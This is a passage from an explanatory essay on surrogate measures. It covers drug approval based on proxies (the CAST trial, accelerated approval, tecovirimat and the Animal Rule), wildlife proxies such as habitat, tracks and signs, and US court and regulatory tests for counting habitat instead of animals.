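Among patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 2.6 times as common in patients taking the drugs as in those on placebo.

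A trial that counted non-fatal events instead of deaths would have made the drugs look harmless, because non-fatal rhythm disturbances, fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. The drugs may have made such events more lethal without making them more frequent, but Echt and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second phase, CAST-II, and it did no better. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it. Over the longer term, arrhythmia caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The investigators stopped the trial early because a survival benefit looked very unlikely.

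### Why suppressing the beats did not save lives

The standard example of the surrogate paradox comes from these heart-rhythm drugs, which reduced irregular heartbeats but more than doubled deaths. Prentice's independence condition failed in this case. If it had held, and fewer irregular beats went with a lower risk of death, a drug that reduced those beats could only have reduced deaths.

The drugs caused a net increase of about 48 deaths per thousand patients, but this doesn't show that the extra beats are harmless. If suppressing the beats prevented half of the arrhythmia deaths seen on placebo, or about 11 per thousand, then the drugs' other effects killed about 59 per thousand. If the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them prevented no deaths and the other effects killed about 48 per thousand. CAST cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it randomised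 patients to drugs that could affect survival in ways other than suppressing the beats.

People can also overextend a finding that a proxy has failed by applying it to populations that weren't studied. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST justified the warning against flecainide for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but that doctors later applied the warning to patients with thickened hearts and other conditions that CAST never tested.

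### Accelerated approval

In 1992, three years after the safety board's review, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created *accelerated approval*, a formal route for approving drugs based on proxies. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Since the end of 2022, FDA has also been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants approval.

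"Reasonably likely" is a much lower standard than Prentice's conditions or a high trial-level *R*². The arrangement allows a temporary decision based on a weak link between the indirect measure and the target, on the understanding that someone will measure the target later. How well it works therefore depends on the confirming trials.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted to cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19. The other 7 had no results yet.

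FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, because it accepts other evidence as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023. Only 19 were based on longer survival, while 21 were based on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. In those 21 cases FDA confirmed one proxy with another, and the second proxy's link to survival varies a great deal between cancers.

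A drug with an unconfirmed benefit may still work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real effect on survival. Still, the figures reflect poorly on the "reasonably likely" standard, because patients took some of these drugs for years before anyone learned whether they helped.

### The Animal Rule

Accelerated approval requires trial participants who have the disease, and for some threats there are none. Smallpox no longer circulates, and no researcher could ethically expose volunteers to it or to nerve gas. In such cases, FDA's *Animal Rule*, in place since 2002, allows the agency to accept animal studies as evidence that a drug works. FDA does not use the rule when ordinary or accelerated approval is possible.

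The rule covers only treatments for serious or life-threatening harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* gives four conditions for relying on the animal evidence:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that researchers know well enough as a model of the human response.
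3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Data on how the product moves through and acts on the body, in animals and in people, allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still show in people that the product is safe. After approval, it must study the product in real use if an opportunity arises and the study would be ethical. It must also tell patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals alone.

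The four conditions require reasons to think that the animals resemble people in the ways that matter. They don't require a calibration study, because nobody can measure survival in both animals and people exposed to the same threat. The fourth condition is the most concrete, since researchers can safely measure how much of a drug reaches a volunteer's blood. The second guards against a peculiarity of one species, but not against a problem that all the animal experiments share. For instance, researchers know when they infected an animal and can start treatment on whatever day they choose, while doctors usually have to wait for a patient to fall ill and seek help.

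### Tecovirimat and the animal evidence

Tecovirimat, sold as Tpoxx, is an antiviral drug that FDA approved for smallpox in 2018. It blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread from cell to cell. The approval relied on tests that used animals in place of people and other viruses in place of smallpox. FDA explains that the smallpox virus is difficult to use in animals, so the developers infected primates with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus.

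The Hospitalist reported that about 95% of the animals in the primate studies survived on the drug, compared with 5% on placebo. The lowest dose that kept more than 90% of the monkeys alive was 10 mg per kilogram of body weight each day for 14 days. Rabbits did similarly well on 40 mg per kilogram.

To choose a human dose, the researchers compared drug concentrations in the animals' blood instead of scaling up the doses, because the species absorb and break down the drug differently. Rabbits received four times the monkeys' dose per kilogram, yet their blood concentration averaged 138 nanograms per millilitre, against 598 in the monkeys. Aiming for the monkeys' level in humans was the cautious choice, since it was more than four times the level at which the rabbits survived.

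The human evidence then came from a trial in 449 healthy volunteers. *From neglected to notoriety* reports that 359 of them supplied safety data on tecovirimat. They took 600 mg twice a day for 14 days and generally tolerated it well, and the drug reached levels in their blood at least as high as those that worked against the virus in animals. Because the volunteers were healthy, the trial could not show whether the drug would cure anyone.

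The timing of treatment already looked important. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes an experiment in which 83% of monkeys survived if treatment began four days after infection, 50% if it began after six, and none if they were untreated. *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat* (2018) reports survival of 67%, 100% and 50% among monkeys that inhaled the virus and began treatment on days 6, 7 and 8, respectively. The uneven results probably reflect small groups. Late treatment still saved some monkeys, but only treatment that began within about four days made the illness milder.

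### Two trials in people with mpox

European regulators had also authorised tecovirimat for mpox, the disease that monkeypox virus causes in people. That approval relied on only one substitution, monkeys for people, because the virus was the same. In 2022 mpox spread around the world, which allowed researchers to test the drug in patients.

The first large trial, PALM007, took place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where clade I, the more dangerous of the virus's two main branches, circulates. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that investigators randomly assigned 295 patients to the drug and 302 to placebo. Neither patients nor staff knew who was receiving which. Everyone had at least one skin lesion and received supportive care. The main outcome was the number of days until the lesions healed.

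The median healing time was 7 days on tecovirimat and 8 on placebo. Patients on the drug healed at a 13% higher rate, with an interval from 3% lower to 31% higher, so the trial did not rule out a small benefit. The drug did not clear the virus noticeably sooner. Across both groups, 1.7% of patients died, compared with 4.6% of reported cases in the country in 2023.

STOMP tested the drug against clade II mpox, which caused the global outbreak of 2022. In *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*, Zucker, Fischer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 412 adults in seven countries to tecovirimat (275) or placebo (137). The main analysis covered the 336 who had laboratory-confirmed mpox and active lesions. By day 29, an estimated 83% on the drug and 84% on placebo had recovered. The rate of recovery was 2% lower on the drug, with an interval from 26% lower to 31% higher. Pain and viral clearance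 were also similar in the two groups.

Patients in STOMP who got worse could switch to open-label tecovirimat. CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* reports that only 9 of the 137 placebo patients did so, too few for their treatment with the drug to have hidden a large benefit. Joseph Eron, who chairs the research network behind STOMP, said that scientists had widely expected the drug to work and that the trial had conclusively shown that it didn't.

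Two smaller or less fully reported trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, were also negative. In March 2026 EMA's medicines committee recommended ending the drug's use for mpox but left its authorisation for smallpox in place.

### How far the trials test the animal evidence

The trials showed clearly that tecovirimat did little or nothing for patients like those who took part. It is harder to say how much the trials count against the animal evidence, because they differed from the monkey studies in several ways.

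| | Monkey studies for approval | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Monkeypox | Monkeypox, clade I | Monkeypox, clade II |
| Severity | Nearly always fatal if untreated | 1.7% died across both groups | Rarely fatal |
| Typical start of treatment | Days after a known infection | 6 days after symptoms began | 8 days after symptoms began |
| Main outcome | Survival | Time to healing | Time to recovery |

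Severity matters because the approval was based on survival, and neither trial could show whether the drug saves lives. PALM007 had only about ten deaths. If tecovirimat had halved the risk of dying, we would expect about seven deaths on placebo and three on the drug, a difference too small to detect.

The patients most likely to die were also scarce in the trials. Sofos, Pana and Drikakis (2026), in *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, point out that the drug remains effectively untested in groups including pregnant people and those with advanced HIV or other immune disorders. In STOMP, high-risk patients all received the drug in a separate group, so they had no placebo group for comparison. These patients' illness most resembles the lethal infections in monkeys, but the drug may not help them. Doctors have reported resistant virus in patients with advanced HIV who took it for a long time.

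In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) returned to monkeys to test whether late treatment could explain the failures. They infected 32 macaques with a clade II virus at a dose that most untreated animals survive. One group of eight began treatment on day 2, before symptoms; another on day 5, as lesions appeared; and a third on day 9, at the peak of the illness. The last eight received no treatment.

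Starting treatment on day 2 almost entirely prevented progressive lesions, and starting on day 5 reduced a combined measure of their number and duration about 35-fold. Starting on day 9 had no clear effect on lesions and barely changed the amount of virus in the blood. By day 9 the monkeys had had lesions for about four days, and many of the trial patients probably started treatment at a similar stage.

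The experiment also exposed a problem with the trials' main outcome, time to healing. Lesions took just as long to heal in every group of monkeys, including those in which the drug had sharply reduced both lesions and virus. Time to healing may mostly reflect how quickly skin repairs itself, which would make it a poor proxy for the drug's effect on the virus. But this can't fully explain why the human trials found no benefit, since they also measured the virus and found no benefit on that measure either.

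There are reasons to be cautious about this defence of the drug. SIGA Technologies, which makes tecovirimat, paid for the study, and its employees helped design it and interpret the data. The staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. The PALM007 results offer only weak support for the timing explanation. Patients treated within seven days of their first symptoms healed 16% faster on the drug, while those treated later showed no difference, but the intervals around the two results overlap widely. Only a human trial of much earlier treatment could settle the question, perhaps in people who have been exposed but are not yet ill.

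The timing explanation preserves the claim that tecovirimat works against smallpox, but only for people who receive it early. In an attack, health workers might reach some contacts of known patients in time, but many others would come to hospital only after a rash had appeared. Their survival rate would probably be lower than the 95% seen in monkeys, though the experiments with delayed treatment suggest that the drug might still save some of them. The approved product information, as summarised in CenterWatch's *Tpoxx (tecovirimat)*, also warns that survival rates in animals may not predict those in patients.

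EMA's split decision is reasonable. For mpox, regulators now have direct evidence from patients, which outweighs the monkey studies. For smallpox, they still have only the animal studies, and the trials raised no new safety concerns. It makes sense to keep a safe drug in reserve against a disease that could kill many people, even if the evidence that it works is too weak to justify counting on it to save 19 patients out of 20.

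## Forest habitat as a measure of spotted owl numbers

Ecologists can check a habitat map against real owls, whereas nobody can test a smallpox drug on smallpox patients, because there are none. But surveying owls is expensive. Northern spotted owls live in forests from British Columbia to northern California. They are active at night, and each pair ranges over many square kilometres. Mapping the trees from aerial photographs and satellite images costs far less than sending field crews to find the birds, so land managers have often used the area of suitable forest as a proxy for the number of owls.

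The calculation is

population = density × area.

If a calibration study intensively surveys a few places and finds 2 owls per 1,000 hectares of old forest, and a map shows 100,000 hectares of old forest in the region, the estimate is 200 owls. This assumes that the density is the same throughout the region's old forest and doesn't change in later years.

Counting the owls directly requires an assumption too, because surveyors miss some of them. On average,

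expected count = detection probability × population,

where the detection probability is the chance that a survey finds an owl that is there. Suppose the region has 200 owls and surveyors find 60% of them, for a count of 120. Ten years later they count 60. The population may have halved, but it is also possible that all 200 owls are still there and the detection probability fell from 60% to 30%, since 0.3 × 200 = 60. The owls may have called less, or the crews may have gone out on windier nights.

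Ecologists can tell these explanations apart if they also measure how many owls they miss. If a survey finds 60 owls, including 15 of the 50 marked owls known to be in the area, the detection probability is about 0.3 and the estimated population is 60/0.3 = 200. Repeated visits also help, because a pair that surveyors find in May and June but not in April was probably there in April too. The correction is especially important for spotted owls, which tend to call less when a larger competitor, the barred owl, is nearby.

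### Old forest and the Northwest Forest Plan

The US government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened in 1990, mainly because of logging. There were good reasons to link the owl to old forest. It nests in cavities and broken tops of large trees and hunts flying squirrels and other small mammals among them. Radio-tracking in the 1970s and 1980s had shown that owls used old forest far more than they would have by chance.

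The 1994 Northwest Forest Plan covered nearly 10 million hectares of federal land and placed much of the old forest there in reserves. According to the US Forest Service, one purpose of the plan was to conserve and restore old forest that would help threatened species recover. The planners expected owl numbers to keep falling for some decades while younger trees in the reserves matured, so an early decline would not have been evidence that the plan was failing.

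Officials also hoped to use habitat to monitor owl numbers. Under a plan published in 1999, field crews would catch, mark and re-sight owls, which is slow and costly, until researchers could predict owl numbers from habitat maps well enough to replace much of the fieldwork. That switch never happened. The crews' data showed that owl numbers no longer rose and fell with forest area.

### The arrival of the barred owl

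In 2021 Alan Franklin and colleagues combined 26 years of data from 11 study areas in Washington, Oregon and California. Each year, crews had returned to the same territories, imitated owl calls, put coloured bands on the legs of owls they caught and recorded which banded owls they saw again. If a crew missed an owl one year and saw it the next, it had been alive all along. Such gaps reveal the detection probability, so the researchers could estimate survival without mistaking missed owls for dead ones. The yearly rate of change is then

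λ = share of owls that survive and stay + recruits per existing owl.

For example, if 85% of owls survive and stay, and recruits add another 8%, λ is 0.93 and the population shrinks by 7% a year.

Owl populations fell by 6–9% a year in six of the study areas and by 2–5% a year in the other five. A population that shrinks by 7% a year falls to 19% of its original size after 23 years, and one that shrinks by 3% a year falls to half. In seven areas, no more than 35% of the 1995 population remained. The study areas were not a random sample of the owl's range, but an unlucky choice of sites is unlikely to explain declines in all 11. Over the plan's first two decades, the area of nesting forest on federal land shrank by only a few per cent. A manager who estimated owl numbers by multiplying that area by the old density would have reported only a small loss.

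The main cause was the barred owl, which is native to eastern North America but spread west during the twentieth century and had reached Washington and Oregon by the 1970s. It is larger than the spotted owl, eats a wider range of prey and lives at higher densities in the same forests. Franklin and colleagues found that where barred owls were present, fewer spotted owls survived and fewer new ones joined the population. Spotted owls also abandoned territories more often and were slower to recolonise them.

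This was still a correlation, and barred owls might have moved into territories that spotted owls were already losing for some other reason. David Wiens and colleagues tested this with an experiment in five study areas, also published in 2021. Crews removed barred owls, mostly by shooting them, from part of each area and left them alone in the rest. The researchers compared the spotted owls in both parts before and after the removals began. A hard winter would affect both parts, and a difference in forest quality would have existed from the start, so neither could easily explain a gap that appeared only after the removals.

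Spotted owls declined by 12.1% a year where barred owls remained and by 0.2% a year where crews removed them by shooting. After five years at those rates, 52 of every 100 spotted owls would be left in the first case and 99 in the second. Removal helped mainly by improving spotted owls' survival. It nearly stopped the decline but did not produce a recovery, and barred owls tend to return once the shooting stops.

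The estimate from forest area failed because owl density collapsed while forest area barely changed. Even a perfectly accurate calibration study from 1980 would not have predicted the barred owl invasion, however large its sample. Similarly, better treatments later weakened the link between delayed progression and survival in bowel cancer by adding an influence on survival that was absent from the earlier data.

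Franklin and colleagues found that old forest still mattered. Owls declined more slowly in landscapes with more suitable habitat, but the extra habitat did not reverse the decline. Forest area is probably best understood as a limit on how many owls a region can support. We can reasonably infer from a map that clearing a forest will harm the owls there, but a standing forest is not evidence enough that its owls are doing well. This matters when an agency asks a court to accept habitat measurements in place of an owl count.

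### Forest area and marbled murrelets

Habitat has been a better guide to numbers of the marbled murrelet, a threatened seabird that nests in many of the same forests. Murrelets lay their eggs on the broad limbs of old conifers, usually within 30 km of the sea. Their nests are very hard to find, but crews can count the birds with marine radar as they fly from the ocean to the forest.

*Relationships between habitat area, habitat quality, and populations of nesting Marbled Murrelets* (Burger and Waterhouse, 2009) reviewed seven studies that compared radar counts of murrelets with the area of likely nesting forest in each watershed. In all seven, a straight line fitted the relationship reasonably well. Much of the evidence came from *Application of radar surveys in the management of nesting habitat* (Burger, Chatwin and colleagues, 2004), which compared 101 watersheds in British Columbia using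 counts of about 18,000 birds, roughly a quarter to a third of the province's estimated population. On a larger scale, the area of nesting habitat accounted for 88% of the variation in murrelet numbers at sea across nine stretches of the US west coast.

A straight-line relationship across watersheds doesn't show what happens after logging. Displaced birds might crowd into the remaining trees, so that density would rise as area fell and the formula would exaggerate the loss. The radar studies found no sign of this. In Clayoquot Sound, on Vancouver Island, logged watersheds had fewer murrelets than their original forest area would predict, and the birds were not packed more densely into the remaining forest. Researchers who climbed randomly chosen trees found 0.3 to 0.7 visible nests per hectare in a heavily logged area, compared with averages of 0.53 and 0.60 in two less disturbed ones. These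 estimates are rough, but they are consistent with the radar results.

The density used in the formula varies by region. West Vancouver Island had more murrelets per hectare of habitat than the British Columbia mainland, perhaps because the forest or the feeding at sea was better. Applying the island's density to the mainland would therefore overestimate the mainland population. The radar counts are also a proxy for breeding, since they include birds without nests.

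Forestry planners also want to know whether they could protect a smaller area by choosing the best forest. In surveys from low-flying aircraft, 92% of 118 known nests were in the top three of six habitat grades. One model of Clayoquot Sound found that murrelets were twice as likely to use the top two grades as the bottom two, but found little difference between "excellent" and "good". Burger and Waterhouse considered it premature to assume that the highest-ranked forest would hold significantly more nests. A plan that traded area for quality would therefore rely on a weaker relationship than the one the radar studies tested.

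Forest area also works better for comparing places than for tracking changes over a few years. Boat surveys around Washington's Olympic Peninsula suggested that murrelet numbers rose by about 71% between 2000 and 2003. Old forest could not have grown nearly that much in three years, so a habitat estimate would not have shown the increase. However, radar counts, which are also fairly direct, showed no comparable change at sites on the peninsula, so the increase may not have been real.

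### How well habitat predicts abundance in general

Ecologists often estimate habitat quality from the number of animals living there, but poor habitat can hold more animals than good habitat. In *Density as a Misleading Indicator of Habitat Quality* (1983), Beatrice Van Horne explained that dominant adults may hold the best territories and drive younger animals into poor ones. Suppose a good wood has 10 adults that together raise 10 surviving young a year, while a poor wood of the same size has 20 displaced animals that raise 2. The poor wood has twice the density but produces far fewer young. Animals may also stay for years after a habitat deteriorates. Van Horne therefore argued that a measure of habitat quality should include survival and reproduction as well as density.

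Her argument also applies to the computer models now used for much of this work. A *species distribution model* relates the places where people have recorded a species to conditions such as temperature, rainfall and vegetation, then gives every location a suitability score. Records of where a species occurs are much more common than good counts, so a score that also predicted abundance would be very useful.

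Habitat suitability predicts abundance only moderately well. Across 450 comparisons from 30 studies, the correlation between the two averaged 0.55, so suitability accounted for about 30% of the variation in abundance. The average was 0.58 for models that included local conditions such as soil moisture or the size of habitat patches, but only 0.30 for models based on climate alone. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because when a study had tried several modelling methods, the analysts used the one with the highest correlation. They also preferred results from the data used to build a model over results from data held back to test it.

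The results were weaker for 200 North American bird species whose numbers volunteers record each year along fixed routes. Suitability and density were positively correlated in 54% of the species, but suitability rarely accounted for more than 5% of the variation in density. Missing information about the environment only partly explains this weak relationship. When researchers simulated species and gave the model the variables that controlled their growth, suitability still accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in density.

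How well these models perform also depends on what they predict. *Species distribution models rarely predict the biology of real populations* (Lee-Yaw, McCune and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 201 studies that checked predictions against independent data. About 53% of the studies gave some support to predictions of where a species occurs. Support was weaker for predictions of abundance, and weaker still for predictions of how well animals or plants survive and reproduce. Studies of a single species reported more success than studies of many, possibly because researchers are less likely to publish a single-species model that fails. Lee-Yaw and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses to test, especially in conservation.

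Many models also leave out important causes. Frans and Liu (2024), in *Gaps and opportunities in modelling human influence on species distributions*, searched 12,854 articles and found that only 1,429, or 11%, included any measure of human activity in their models. Nearly half of the articles that used such measures to project distributions under future climates held human activity constant. A forest could then keep a high suitability score while a new road or town drove the animals out. Frans and Liu cite a reserve where noise from growing tourism led giant pandas to prefer habitat outside it. As with the barred owl, the vegetation inside the reserve could still look suitable.

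### Estimating tigers from their tracks

Tracks and droppings can give unreliable counts of an animal, even though they seem to be more direct evidence than a habitat map, since only that animal can leave them. India once estimated its tiger population by trying to identify individuals from their paw prints. Officials used this method to claim a population of 3,642 when tigers had disappeared from two important reserves. India then adopted a system that combined surveys of tiger signs with photographs from automatic cameras.

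Tigers have individual stripe patterns, so researchers can recognise the same animal in different photographs and estimate how many tigers the cameras missed. Camera trapping is accurate but expensive. Jhala, Qureshi and Gopal (2011), in *Can the abundance of tigers be assessed from their signs*, compared camera estimates with the frequency of paw prints and droppings at the same sites. A model based on these signs explained 95% of the variation in tiger density, and collecting the signs cost 7% as much as camera trapping. However, signs were not a good way to follow changes in density over time. The cameras had an 80% chance of detecting a change of just over 12%, while the sign model had a 50–85% chance of detecting declines of more than 30%.

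In 2015 Arjun Gopalaswamy, Ullas Karanth and colleagues argued that 95% was implausibly high. Their mathematical model accounted for how often surveyors miss signs and how much tiger numbers vary between sites, and it predicted an *R*² below 0.40 for such a relationship. In their own data from eight reserves, the *R*² between droppings and tiger density was 0.0004.

In *Twisted tale of the tiger* (2019), Qureshi, Gopal and Jhala defended their method by criticizing those data. At three of the eight sites, the measurements of droppings and tiger density were taken two to seven years apart. At Bandipur, researchers had estimated tiger density in 1999 and collected droppings in 2006. Tiger numbers can change a great deal in seven years, so the lack of correlation at such sites is weak evidence that signs fail to track tiger numbers.

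They also accused the critics of confusing two detection probabilities. A survey that finds nine of ten droppings and one that finds only one of ten both detect that tigers are present. The chance of detecting any tigers at a site is therefore different from the chance of finding a particular dropping. The two are related, though. If surveyors have an independent chance *r* of finding each of *n* signs, their chance of finding at least one is

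1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* = 0.1, that chance is 65% at a site with ten signs but only 19% at a site with two. In *How “science” can facilitate the politicization of charismatic megafauna counts* (Gopalaswamy, Elliot and colleagues, 2022), the critics replied that the defence had overlooked a known relation between detection probability and abundance, and that models based on signs had failed to give reproducible results for tigers or lions.

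The mismatched dates make the near-zero correlation poor evidence against the method, but a single calibration with an *R*² of 0.95 doesn't show that the same relationship holds in other forests and years. One of the 2015 paper's authors took a milder view in comments published by WildCRU, a wildlife research unit at Oxford, saying that calibration can work well "if the correlations are tight and consistent, but often they aren't". New surveys that paired signs with camera estimates at sites outside the original study would directly test whether the relationship holds more widely.

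The dispute also extends to a political claim by India's prime minister, who announced in 2019 that the country had met its target of doubling its tigers, from an estimated 1,411 in 2006 to 2,967 in 2018. Gopalaswamy and colleagues argue that the official figures understate the uncertainty and that a doubling in 12 years is implausibly fast. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the national surveys never relied on signs alone. In 2014 cameras photographed 1,506 individual tigers, and researchers estimated 77% of the national total of 2,226 without extrapolating from signs or habitat. This supports the 2014 total well but the trend less well, because the surveys changed their methods and areas over time. For instance, the 2010 total included the Sundarbans mangrove forest, which the 2006 survey left out.

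### Species missing from the data

A calibration can be accurate for every case used to make it and still be wrong for others. Researchers can compare a proxy with its target only where they can measure both, and those cases may differ systematically from the rest.

Estimates of how farming affects wildlife have this problem, because most of the data comes from common and conspicuous species. The University of Liverpool's *Elusive species face the greatest threat from human land use*, an announcement from December 2025, reports that intensive farmland may support only 18% of its original biodiversity. Earlier estimates, which left out poorly recorded species, had put the figure at 47%. In a made-up example where 20 of 100 species are easy to record and keep half their numbers, while the other 80 are elusive and keep a tenth, a survey of only the first 20 would put the average at 50% instead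 of 18%.

The error arises because species that are easier to find also tend to cope better with farming, so more records of the same 20 species would not remove it. The preprint version of the Liverpool study, *Hard-to-sample species are more sensitive to land-use change*, suggests that the traits that make species hard to detect may also make them more sensitive to human activity. For example, a rare spider that lives only in undisturbed leaf litter would be hard to find, and ploughing could easily wipe it out.

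To correct the bias, the Liverpool researchers used survey data on more than 4,000 species of plants, birds and spiders to estimate how a species' response to farming varied with how often people had recorded it. They then extended that pattern to more than 270,000 species in a public database of sightings. The 18% is therefore a projection from the better-known species to the others. It depends on the pattern holding for species with very few records, where there is little data to check it. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. Researchers could test both by searching intensively for elusive species on a random sample of farmed and natural sites.

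## The legal test for counting habitat instead of animals

Two US statutes have led courts and agencies to specify when habitat can stand in for a count of animals. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 requires the US Forest Service to manage each national forest under a plan that provides for a diversity of plants and animals. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits people from harming protected species without authorisation, and requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise those species.

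Forest law is about whether a species can persist in a forest. The Endangered Species Act also requires estimating how much a particular project will harm the animals in its path, which is harder to do from a habitat map.

### Habitat as a proxy in the national forests

Regulations from 1982 required the Forest Service to maintain viable populations of native vertebrates, meaning populations with enough breeding animals, spread widely enough, to continue. The Service also had to choose *management indicator species*, whose condition would show how other species with similar needs were doing, and monitor the indicator species' numbers. It often measured their habitat instead, and environmental groups sued.

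A 2006 note in the Tulane Environmental Law Journal, *Environmental Protection Information Center v. United States Forest Service*, traces the dispute. In *Inland Empire Public Lands Council v. United States Forest Service* (1996), the plaintiffs challenged timber sales in the Kootenai National Forest. The Forest Service had estimated how much habitat each species needed to survive and checked that enough would remain. The plaintiffs wanted it to examine the size and trend of each population, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with the Service. The judges recognised that the method assumed a species would survive if its habitat did, and they considered this reasonable.

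Appeals courts for other regions read the same regulations as requiring population data, so whether the Service had to count animals depended partly on where the forest was. Even the Ninth Circuit attached conditions to using habitat instead. In a 2005 case about goshawks, it held that the Service needed reliable knowledge of how much habitat a species requires, and of what quality, and a reliable way to measure existing habitat. The Service lost one case because a monitoring report had shown that its habitat data were out of date, and another because it never explained how it had identified suitable habitat.

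The case that gave the Tulane note its title concerned a timber sale in California's Klamath National Forest that would remove 14 acres of spotted owl nesting habitat and degrade another 51 acres from high to moderate quality. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit again allowed the Service to assess the effect on wildlife from habitat alone. According to the note's subtitle, the court "Questionably Renders Habitat as a Proxy Beyond Question".

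In *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges settled the test. The Service may rely on habitat alone if it describes the quantity and quality of habitat the species needs and explains how it measured them. Courts will then defer to the Service unless it has made a clear error of judgement.

An unpublished ruling from the same court, *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Forest Service* (2011), shows how little evidence about the animals this test can require. The Service planned to log part of a burned forest where Allen's lappet-browed bats might roost under the loose bark of dead pines. It promised to leave five to seven dead trees per acre on some sites and three to five large ones on the rest. The judges said this exceeded the averages of 2.6 to 4.3 per acre that a study had found adequate for bats, although a site with three would fall within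 that range. The Service admitted that little was known about how the bats choose a roost, and its suggestion that the area could support more bats assumed that only loose bark mattered. The court upheld the decision without asking for any evidence of how many bats lived there.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Big Thorne Project and 2008 Tongass Forest Plan* (2017), a case about logging on an Alaskan island. The forest shelters deer that a rare wolf eats, so the Service's plan for the forest called for enough habitat to support 18 deer per square mile "where possible". The project area already had less habitat than that, and the logging would reduce it further. Two of the three judges nevertheless upheld the project. They treated the figure as an aspiration and held that an agency may support its conclusions with studies, models, experts or any other legitimate evidence. The third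 judge objected that the plan had no mechanism to ensure the wolves' survival. The court also noted that newer regulations give forest officials even more discretion than the 1982 rules did.

### When one proxy stands for another

The *proxy-on-proxy* method has two steps. Habitat stands for an indicator species, and the indicator species stands for others. (Some judges also use the term for the first step alone.)

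Each step can lose information. Suppose habitat correlates at 0.7 with the number of indicator animals, that number correlates at 0.7 with the number of some rarer animal, and habitat has no other connection with the rarer animal. The correlation between habitat and the rarer animal's numbers is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so habitat accounts for about 24% of the variation in those numbers. The correlation could be higher if the rarer animal depends directly on the same habitat, but then the indicator species adds little unless someone monitors it.

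*Native Ecosystems Council v. Tidwell* (2010) concerned the Forest Service's approval of grazing in a Montana national forest. The agency had used sagebrush habitat as a proxy for sage grouse, and sage grouse as a proxy for other animals that depend on sagebrush. The Ninth Circuit rejected the method because there were virtually no sage grouse in the area. An indicator species that is missing from supposedly suitable habitat cannot show that the habitat supports other animals, and its absence is also a reason to doubt that the habitat is a good proxy for the indicator species itself.

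The same court was more lenient in a 2017 case summarised in Perkins Coie's *Forest Service Properly Analyzed Potential Impacts of Forest Restoration Project* (2017). The Service used habitat as a proxy for the pine marten, and the marten as a proxy for the fisher, a larger animal in the weasel family. Nobody had seen a marten in the project area since 1995. The court still accepted the method because martens are hard to detect, people had seen them elsewhere in the forest, and the forest plan allowed monitoring through habitat. This is hard to reconcile with the court's reasoning about sage grouse. However, the plaintiffs had conceded that the Service knew what habitat martens need and could measure it reliably, which left them few grounds to challenge the method.

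A trial judge explained more clearly how the first step can fail. In *Conservation Congress v. United States Forest Service*, a dispute over thinning and logging in northern California, Karlton (2008) considered the use of mule deer to represent two types of habitat. Mule deer had been declining since the early 1960s. The state blamed the loss of young, open vegetation, a deer conservation group blamed predators, and the Service wrote in its own report that the data were inconclusive. Karlton concluded that the Service could not use habitat as a proxy without knowing whether habitat was driving the deer's numbers.

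The Service replied that it could control only habitat. Karlton answered that monitoring was meant to show how logging affects animals, and that the Service had turned the animals into a proxy for the habitat. His reasoning resembles the statistical objection to an unmeasured common cause or a missing influence. But he decided the case shortly before courts had to defer more to the Service under *McNair*, so a later judge might have let the same analysis stand.

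### Surrogates under the Endangered Species Act

A federal agency must consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service, or the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine species, before it goes ahead with a project likely to harm a protected species. The service it consults then writes a *biological opinion* on whether the project would jeopardise the species.

If the project would not jeopardise the species but would still harm some animals, the opinion includes an *incidental take statement*, which limits how much "take" the project may cause. "Take" is the Act's word for killing, wounding, capturing, harassing or otherwise harming an animal. An agency that stays within the limit and follows the attached conditions does not break the law. If it exceeds the limit, it must reopen the consultation immediately.

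The simplest limit is a number of animals, and the courts have held that Congress preferred one. But nobody can enforce a limit of ten dead fish if the fish are tiny and the water is murky. The wildlife agencies adopted a rule on substitutes in 2015. eCFR's *Consultation Procedures*, the government's online text as of 17 August 2026, allows a surrogate such as habitat, ecological conditions or a similarly affected species if the biological opinion or take statement does three things:

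1. It describes the causal link between the surrogate and take of the protected species.
2. It explains why counting individual animals is not practical, either to set the limit or to monitor it.
3. It sets a clear standard for determining when the project has exceeded the limit.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Proposed 50 CFR 402 regulation revisions* (2025) would keep all three requirements.

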